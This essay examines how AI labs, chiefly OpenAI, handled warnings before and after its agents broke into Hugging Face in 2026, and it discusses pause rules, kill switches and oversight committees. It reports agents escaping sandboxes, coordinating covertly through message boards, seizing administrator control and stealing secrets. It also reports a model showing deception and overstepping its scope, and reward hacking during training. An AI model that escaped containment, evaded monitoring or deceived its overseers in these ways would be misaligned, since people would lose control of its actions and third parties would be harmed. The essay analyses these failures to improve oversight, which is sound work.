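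In an invented example, a company gets 100 top-priority alerts in a year, and 10 of them are real. Within 30 minutes, staff confirm four of the real ones and clear 60 of the false ones, leaving six real alerts and 30 false ones that nobody can settle in time. Pausing work by default would stop all six remaining breaches but also cause 30 needless pauses, while continuing by default would let the six breaches run on.

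That is five needless pauses for each extra breach stopped, so the new default is worth having if letting one breach continue does more harm than five short pauses, which it probably does. A pause of a few hours wastes some computing time and annoys the researchers, while the Hugging Face break-in contributed to a two-week halt in OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its next products. The default would be harder to justify if only one alert in 1,000 were real, because staff might pause hundreds of jobs to stop one breach and would soon look for ways around the rule.

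The default also changes how research teams prepare. A team that has to clear its own alerts in 30 minutes has good reason to keep detailed logs and make its experiments easy to inspect. Under the old default, poor logs helped keep an experiment running because nobody could prove that anything was wrong.

OpenAI has applied the same principle to work that hasn't started. After the break-in, it paused many research jobs until they met new security requirements. Business Today reported in *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to proceed until then, however long that took. OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a written argument that an activity is safe enough, including the evidence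 and assumptions behind it.

A safety case states assumptions that people can check later. If one turns out to be false, the permission to continue no longer has a basis, even if no harm has occurred. OpenAI reasoned this way in September 2026, after an agent reached the internet from a training run that was supposed to be offline.

### What happened when the rules met a real alert

The September event was an early public test of the new arrangements, which only partly worked. On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have live internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer started work three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Up to this point, the response was well within the limits.

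OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as it allows.

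Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) emphasizes the failed shutdown, but the confusion seems to matter at least as much. A person could have ended the run in the first half-hour without any automatic system. The staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the alert didn't call for one. If so, having an automatic backup made them less sure that stopping the run was their job.

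OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found some. Mediafax reports that the monitor had not given all of them the severity level OpenAI expected. Some alerts had also been misread as failed attempts because the agent hadn't obtained the information it requested, even though its requests had reached outside services. A reviewer making that mistake could dismiss a real alert in good faith. OpenAI is revising its procedures for intervening.

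The company has fixed the mechanical part of the problem more thoroughly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that the company introduced in November 2026. Each job gets an identity number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on each team's own code shutting down properly. Once a researcher or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the models.

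But the 35 seconds start only when someone, or some program, decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes this point, and adds that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms. Control Room would have helped with the failed shutdown in September, but the staff would still have had to decide whether to shut the job down.

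### Who should be able to stop the work

Giving on-call staff that power is simple to defend because a pause is usually easy to reverse, sometimes within hours, but the effects of a delay may not be. Companies leave launches to committees and executives because a launch may be hard to undo, affects many more people, and normally allows time to think. A sensible rule is to let anyone on call stop the work but require more authority to restart it.

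It is harder to say whether a safety committee should advise or have a veto. An advisory committee leaves one person clearly responsible for the decision and avoids deadlock in an emergency. Its members may also speak more bluntly when their objections don't automatically cancel a product. But if the chief executive makes the decision, it falls to someone under more commercial pressure than almost anyone else in the company. An adviser whom the chief executive appoints and can decline to reappoint a year later also has a reason to save objections for the worst cases.

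As a middle option, a company could let the chief executive overrule the committee, but only in writing and with a copy to the board within, say, 24 hours. This would keep decisions fast while making an override uncomfortable. OpenAI already promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so automatically notifying the board would be a small addition.

The number of committees matters less than whether one of them is clearly responsible for the decision. Several specialised committees may understand biology or computer security better than one general committee. But a finding about an agent that deceives its testers and breaks into a server could fall under any of them, and the engineer on call shouldn't have to work out which one should handle it.

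Banks and other heavily regulated companies often organise these roles as "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business, who manage their own risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set rules and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board so that management can't easily bury their findings. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that AI developers should adopt this model and set up internal audit teams.

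OpenAI's framework calls for outside auditors to check the security controls on its more dangerous models. A different audit could check decisions by taking 50 past alerts, looking up when each team was paged, and counting how many jobs stopped on time. An unannounced drill might have exposed the faulty shutdown before 20 September. But audits are slow, auditors may not understand a new kind of model, and a clean report can make a board complacent. Audits also suit rules with deadlines much better than judgements about whether a risk is "sufficiently" small.

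### How companies get around their own reviews

A review board can't stop a test it isn't told about. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early, unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such releases. In 2024 the New York Times, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Control Room's demand for a safety case partly addresses this problem, because a job without permission gets no output from the model.

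A company can also decide that a rule doesn't apply. Obsolete reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Safety experts said that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against a misaligned model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

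The framework's wording slightly favors the critics. Its list of required safeguards for a High cyber model includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears beside that list, in the description of the risk, so a reader could think the condition applies to the safeguards too. The problem is that OpenAI both wrote the sentence and decided what it meant, and its decision left it with less work to do. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the framework also leaves that decision to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

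The rules themselves allow some exceptions. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but it again judges for itself whether it has met most of them.

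A review can also weaken even if its rules stay the same, when the people responsible for it leave or lose their standing. Fortune (2026) noted that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026, a few weeks before the company confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

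An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this on 18 August, saying that the company had not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether that is still a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

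The company called the reorganisation streamlining, and there is a decent case for it. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while people who sit with the engineers see problems earlier and can fix them sooner. The change was also not entirely new, since an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was already spread across several teams. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive formally kept the decision rights that the framework had given them.

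The objection is about independence. In terms of the three lines, OpenAI may have moved part of its second line into its first, so that the people who assess a model's dangers now work more closely with the people who want to ship it. It matters who writes the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, because the advisory group can weigh only the evidence it receives. The writers keep some distance from the product teams if they answer to Jain, but much less if a product manager sets their deadlines and bonuses.

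OpenAI slowed Astra down in August, after the reported break-up, so the new arrangement did not prevent a costly but cautious decision. But TNW noted at the time that the company had not said who made that decision.

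## A worked case: OpenAI's missed warnings, May to July 2026

Some people at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from a technical report and a blog post that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Both are OpenAI's accounts of its own conduct, although they include a good deal that embarrasses the company.

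The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards switched off and relied instead on a sandbox, a set of isolated computers with no direct connection to the internet. The sandbox had one deliberate opening, which let agents fetch approved software from Artifactory, an internal service that could reach the internet. Training runs also used Artifactory.

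OpenAI intended most of these agents to work alone. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it lacked. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, using Artifactory as an improvised message board. OpenAI then had five chances to act before it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What someone at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did | Step that failed |
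|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Training continued; any other response is unknown | Routing, perhaps recording |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test | Let the test run | Grading and deciding |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | Repaired it and restarted the tests | Routing, then deciding |
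| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown AI agent system | Asked whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Routing |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in internal accounts | Began stopping the test 5 hours 34 minutes later | Deciding, through slowness |

### Late May: a sighting that stayed with one team

OpenAI's technical report covers the first sighting in one sentence. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team wrote down or whom it told.

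Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known of the internet access since late May. Some employees had known, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know that the message board existed, so the finding either never left the team or went to someone who could not act on it.

The team could have told the security staff, asked someone to close the route to the internet, or asked whoever ran the training to pause it. Agents were still using the route and the message board in late June, so if anyone tried to close them, it didn't work.

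The clearest failure is in routing. Recording may have failed too, which would change the remedy. If the team wrote nothing down, it needed a form and a habit of using it. If it wrote a careful note that stayed in a research channel, the company needed a shared register that the security staff could search.

OpenAI's September statement about a related incident suggests why the finding may not have been escalated. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, which printed the statement in full, the company had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. A researcher who saw it that way would save an agent's odd behaviour for the next safety report and would have no particular reason to alert a security engineer. This is a guess about the May team, but it fits what happened.

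The delay mattered because the models were still in training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research prototype that did most of the damage, and found that severe unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with one another, had increased as the run went on. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board was open. Pausing the run in May might have produced a better-behaved model, but by July OpenAI could only try to contain the existing one.

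### 27 June: the test continues

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Detection and investigation went well. A program noticed the problem, and people confirmed it and found the source. OpenAI then misjudged how serious the problem was and made a poor decision as a result.

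The staff could have stopped the run, cut it off from Artifactory, kept it going with a person watching, or woken someone more senior. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they considered any of these. The word "advised" also leaves unclear who received the advice and who had the final say.

The responders didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the previous evening. The agents kept that control for more than a week, and OpenAI discovered it only on 5 July. A longer look at the service on 27 June might have revealed it, but by then the alert probably seemed to have an explanation. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a responder who traced signs of hacking to it could easily think the alert was explained. The responders still needed to establish whether the hacking had stayed inside the test, and their own findings showed that it hadn't.

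That explanation is an inference, because nobody has published the staff's reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report included essentially none of its employees' thinking. This omission matters because the case depends on a human judgement.

The 27 June finding got lost the same way the May one did. On-call staff had identified the message board and connected it to a particular test. Eight days later, the leaders of a much larger response to trouble in the same service didn't know about the finding.

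### 5–7 July: repair and restart

Late on 4 July, a Saturday and a US public holiday, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. An alert followed on Sunday. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings, and concluded that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident.

Their security response was competent. They took the service offline, preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they had found and brought up a rebuilt version. They reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, on 6 July. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

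Later documents show that rebuilding Artifactory wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, and that the leaders of the response did not grasp that agents had been coordinating through it. This differs from an early account by Fortune (2026), which reported that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down.

The leaders restarted everything once they had closed the known holes. They could instead have restarted ordinary research but held back the hacking tests, or held back everything until someone had established what the agents had been doing with their access. A leader who had seen the findings from May and June would have had a strong reason to wait. Those findings showed that agents had been passing notes for weeks and had already found more than one way out, so closing one more hole was unlikely to be enough. The leaders made a poor decision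 largely because two earlier findings had not reached them.

The repair worked for about a day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and later that day they had a new message board.

### 11–21 July: the break-in and the link

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, later told a conference that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

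OpenAI already had a monitor for its internal coding agents that might have helped. According to AI News, it reads the full record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end, and alerts safety and security staff to anything anomalous. OpenAI did not run monitors like this on the evaluations involved in the break-in.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack and blamed an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. (Reuters and a Hugging Face co-founder put the first communication between the companies at around 20 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Perhaps the customer enquiry didn't count.)

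OpenAI could reasonably have checked at this point whether its own agents had contacted Hugging Face. It was running hacking tests with large numbers of agents and had just repaired an intrusion in the service those agents used. Some employees also knew that agents had reached the internet before, though perhaps no single person knew all of this.

The alert that finally led to action, about unusual activity in accounts connected with Artifactory, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It was 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

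Five and a half hours is a respectable response time for a security team that has to work out what it is looking at, but agents can do a lot in that time. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, and they later took administrator control of a research cluster. If the half-hour rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards had been in force, and the alert had paged someone at once, a pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents took the secrets.

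All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. This may be coincidence, since agents run every day of the week. But the first judgement probably fell each time to whoever was on call, with fewer colleagues around who might have remembered any earlier alert.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on the responders' list because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. By then, about 55 days had passed since the first internal sighting, and 23 since the June alert. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

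### What OpenAI admits

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that in hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", conceding that the slow response was a mistake and not just that a faster one was possible. It also wrote in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them were among the causes of the incident.

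Security practitioners read the documents much the same way. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance, and to warning signs that staff missed despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. On 27 June, however, staff saw the sign and understood a fair amount of it, so "missed" slightly understates the failure.

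OpenAI has not admitted that anyone senior turned a warning down. That allegation comes from employees.

### The emails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times (reprinted by DT Next) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

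The journalists saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. The account of what followed relies on the word of the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. The article doesn't name the executives who answered, but employees told the journalists that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

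Two employees also said that staff had raised concerns for months about monitoring and about weaknesses in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said that it was still changing its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some development. In the article's account, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of emails. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

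The article reports that executives answered the warnings and gave a reason, so "overruled" would be more accurate than its opening description of them as ignored. The employees had put their concern in writing and sent it to people with the authority to act, which is more than anyone is known to have done with the sighting in May. Better forms and clearer reporting routes would not have helped them, because executives put the release date first.

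The warning was also about a gap, and as far as the article shows, no particular event prompted it. That makes it easier to put off acting on, because an executive can hope that nothing will happen before the launch. But OpenAI's later test of its new monitoring on the July events suggested that the gap was real.

### Other anonymous accounts

Other employees spoke anonymously to Reuters and TIME in July. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, and that nobody monitored the models under evaluation by default. OpenAI's August documents confirm the lack of default monitoring for the evaluations in this case. The claim about workload is unconfirmed, but it would help explain a hurried decision on a Saturday.

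Three people told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. One of them said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these events were linked to the July attack, as Platformer noted when it quoted the story. The accounts closely resemble the message board, but they may not describe the same discovery.

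TIME quoted an employee as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and Senator Richard Blumenthal later repeated the quote in a letter to Altman. If the employee was right, the on-call staff in June may have seen the escape as another of a familiar kind and expected to patch it as usual.

### What remains unknown

The most important open question concerns a different message board, DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site that anyone could edit. Agents also posted there from late May. Willison's timeline shows about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The edits stopped after 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, except for a final burst at the start of July.

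Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers who documented the episode inferred that employees had found out and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September but did not say when it had learned of it.

If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI knew by 22 June that agents were using an outside wiki to coordinate. Five days later, on-call staff, who may never have heard about the wiki, found agents coordinating inside the company's own network and let them continue. Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it learned of such sites and when it told the Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. Without those dates, nobody outside the company can tell how far up it any of the early warnings went.

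Outsiders also don't know who approved the restart on 7 July, or how many similar alerts the on-call staff had examined and rightly let pass. The independent investigators, whose terms OpenAI set, focused on what the agents did. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has since dismissed three members of its safety team who were involved in the investigation.

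### Is this only obvious in hindsight?

The warning signs are easier to spot in hindsight. OpenAI's staff saw them among many other signals while running several tests at once, and OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking on its own without permission. It would be unfair to blame responders for failing to predict that. It is fairer to ask what response each signal justified on the day, leaving aside what later happened at Hugging Face.

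The employees' emails did not justify stopping anything. They justified monitoring the tests, using tools that OpenAI already had.

The sighting in late May is harder to judge. An agent had reached the internet against the rules, and people in the industry knew by then that this could happen. In April, Anthropic had reported that an early version of its Mythos model escaped an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. But OpenAI's agents had so far mostly looked for missing files, and an employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before. A company that halted all training at every such event might never finish a model. The sighting justified little more than telling the security staff that day and pausing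 the affected run until someone had closed the route.

At least one part of OpenAI had already stopped work over unexpected model behaviour, so asking for a pause would not have been strange. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to another long-running model after seeing failures that its evaluations had not captured. By the time of the post, OpenAI had built new evaluations and restored limited access, so the suspension must have come some time earlier.

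The case for stopping on 27 June is strong. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards on the assumption that the sandbox would contain the models. That day's investigation showed agents moving through the network beyond their test and communicating through a channel that OpenAI had never given them. The responders could see from this that the assumption had failed, without having to foresee an attack on another company.

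The staff had good reason to stop the hacking test, because they had investigated the alert and knew that the activity had spread beyond the test. Their best defence is that alarming activity is normal in such tests, and that stopping at every alarm would make the tests useless. This would be persuasive if they had dismissed the alert unread, among hundreds like it. Stopping would also have caused little disruption, since OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations the following week anyway and had them running again by 7 July.

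The tests stopped before the break-in, but it still happened because OpenAI restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing. A stop on 27 June, the date the usual account treats as decisive, might have achieved just as little if OpenAI had then made a quick patch and restarted the tests on the Monday.

So the restart may be the harder decision to excuse. OpenAI's account leaves it unclear whether the responders knew that its own agents had taken over Artifactory. If they knew, they restarted a hacking test two days after seeing its agents break containment. If they didn't, as far as they could tell an unknown intruder had held administrator control of an important research system, and they resumed hacking tests that depended on it before identifying the intruder. Either way, even a leader who had never heard of the message board had reason to keep the tests off for longer.

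## Choosing a response and deciding when to resume

Once a finding reaches someone who can act on it, that person has to choose a response, and the hardest decision is usually whether to stop something. A simple rule is to stop when the chance of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the loss from stopping.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a two-week pause costs 1 unit in idle computers, wages and lost sales, and would prevent a harm of 200 units. The break-even probability is 0.5%, so the company should pause if it thinks the harm is more likely than that. The expected harm is 4 units at a probability of 2%, which justifies the pause, but only 0.2 units at 0.1%, so the company should carry on.

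With these numbers, an engineer who is 98% sure that a training run is harmless should still vote to stop it. The rule assumes that stopping removes the danger. If a pause would prevent only half of the expected harm, the break-even chance doubles to 1%. If nobody fixes anything during the pause, it only delays the harm.

The probability is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody can say whether an agent's chance of breaking into another company is 0.1% or 2%. If both seem equally plausible, the average is 1.05%, and the company should stop, because the higher estimate contributes nearly all of the expected harm.

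A company can also stop briefly to get better information, which can be worthwhile even when a full two-week pause isn't. Suppose its best estimate is 0.3%, which makes the expected harm 0.6 units, too little to justify the full pause. The loss from a two-day stop for testing would be only about 0.14 units, and if the tests caught 80% of real faults in time, they would prevent about 0.48 units of expected harm.

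Irreversible harm causes a different problem. If a biological attack counts as a million units, the break-even chance is one in a million, and no test could show that a model's risk is that low. A company that applied the rule honestly would never release anything, so a company under pressure to release would probably adjust the numbers until the rule allowed it. Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's High and Critical partly avoid this by tying a response to something staff can measure, so nobody has to estimate the odds of a catastrophe in launch week.

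Competition can also weigh against pausing. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, arguing in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as The Next Web reported.

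The argument about rivals has some force against a long halt, since a rival's model might do the same damage anyway. It is much weaker when a company finds that its own agents are getting out of their test environment, because a rival's progress doesn't make those agents any less likely to break into somebody's servers next week.

The rule also adds together losses borne by different people. If the company would bear only 10 of the 200 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own break-even chance rises from 0.5% to 10%. When the chance is between those two figures, continuing benefits the company but harms everyone else.

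A company's own interests can favour stopping. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings that summer, and Fortune (2026) wrote that they appeared to be competing over which was more attuned to safety.

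### Releases that companies held back

In February 2025, trial results suggested that a version of Claude due out soon could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which studies the worst things its models could do, went through the data for hours without reaching a firm answer. Anthropic held back the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for ten days. This account comes from Hvylya, which summarised a TIME investigation and did not report who ordered the delay or what settled the doubt.

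The stopping rule made this an easy decision, even though the finding was uncertain. Ten days is a long delay for a company in this race, but it would do far less harm than a biological attack.

Three months later Anthropic had a similar finding about Claude Opus 4, which did better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. This time it had a plan, because it had pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them, according to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, and Perrigo reported no delay. Preparing the safeguards in advance probably made the finding much easier to act on.

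Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for the model, which it did not intend to release to the public. In internal tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

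Anthropic released a safer version to the public in June, about two months later, and one of its product managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". One drawback was that defenders outside the chosen group had to wait. Starting with a small group still leaves a company more options, because it can widen access at any time but can't undo what people have already done with a model.

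The clearest case of a launch stopped over a model's behaviour came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and had shown "higher levels of deception".

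The decision involved a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it kept working when a task became difficult. Such persistence makes an agent useful but also more likely to work around a restriction, and Jain said it has to be balanced against staying within scope. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, wrote that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model.

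After the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback in 2025, OpenAI promised to let behaviour such as deception block a launch, and in this case it did. However, caution was easier than usual because OpenAI had paused its most advanced training a few days earlier and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

Companies sometimes delay a launch for reasons other than an internal finding. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 because the White House asked it to, though DW reported that the company did not want such requests to become the long-term default.

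### OpenAI's Astra slowdown

OpenAI's actions in August 2026 had two causes. The first was the Hugging Face break-in. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

The second was the finding that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have Critical cyber capabilities. This means roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI dated this conclusion to the night of 6 August in its first post and to 7 August in a later one. It then paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

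Most of the evidence suggests that the two-week pause was a response to the break-in rather than to the Astra finding. In its September post, OpenAI described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident. In the days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Both events probably contributed to the longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run, which lasted until 28 August.

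To its credit, OpenAI announced and acted on its doubts about Astra 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. If it had waited, it could have spent those weeks developing the model under weaker controls.

OpenAI hasn't published a total cost, but it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the roughly 20% monitoring overhead is ongoing. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, though that estimate excludes idle staff and the later launch. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. Since OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

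OpenAI's restrictions on Astra also affected customers. The company initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, and it warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. It acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

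The general version of Astra had launched by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was straining OpenAI's computers so badly that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. So the slowdown did not drive away OpenAI's customers.

It's harder to say what the delay achieved, because OpenAI compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of comparing Astra before and after the pause. Astra did much better than Sol. In a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

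### Rollback, freeze and reassignment at Anthropic

Anthropic made one of the least disruptive corrections on record in February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned one, a habit it had apparently learned from training tasks that did have a reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from before these habits appeared. It then changed the training tasks and resumed, losing three days of training.

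Little work was lost because staff noticed the problem early. Anthropic had not discovered Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more work. A good monitor therefore makes it possible to respond to a problem in training, and also limits the lost work enough that nobody has much reason to resist responding.

Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments in April lasted about a month. Anthropic had a backlog of faulty environments and had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make later monitoring less reliable. Staff traced the error to several wrong settings in code that had grown messy over time, so they rebuilt the whole system. Anthropic did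 not report that training stopped, so the freeze was probably much less disruptive than a month without training.

The same month, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described these moves alongside the company's response to its summer incidents, but Anthropic says they began in early April. The security team directed the effort after concluding that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, rather than in response to any single incident.

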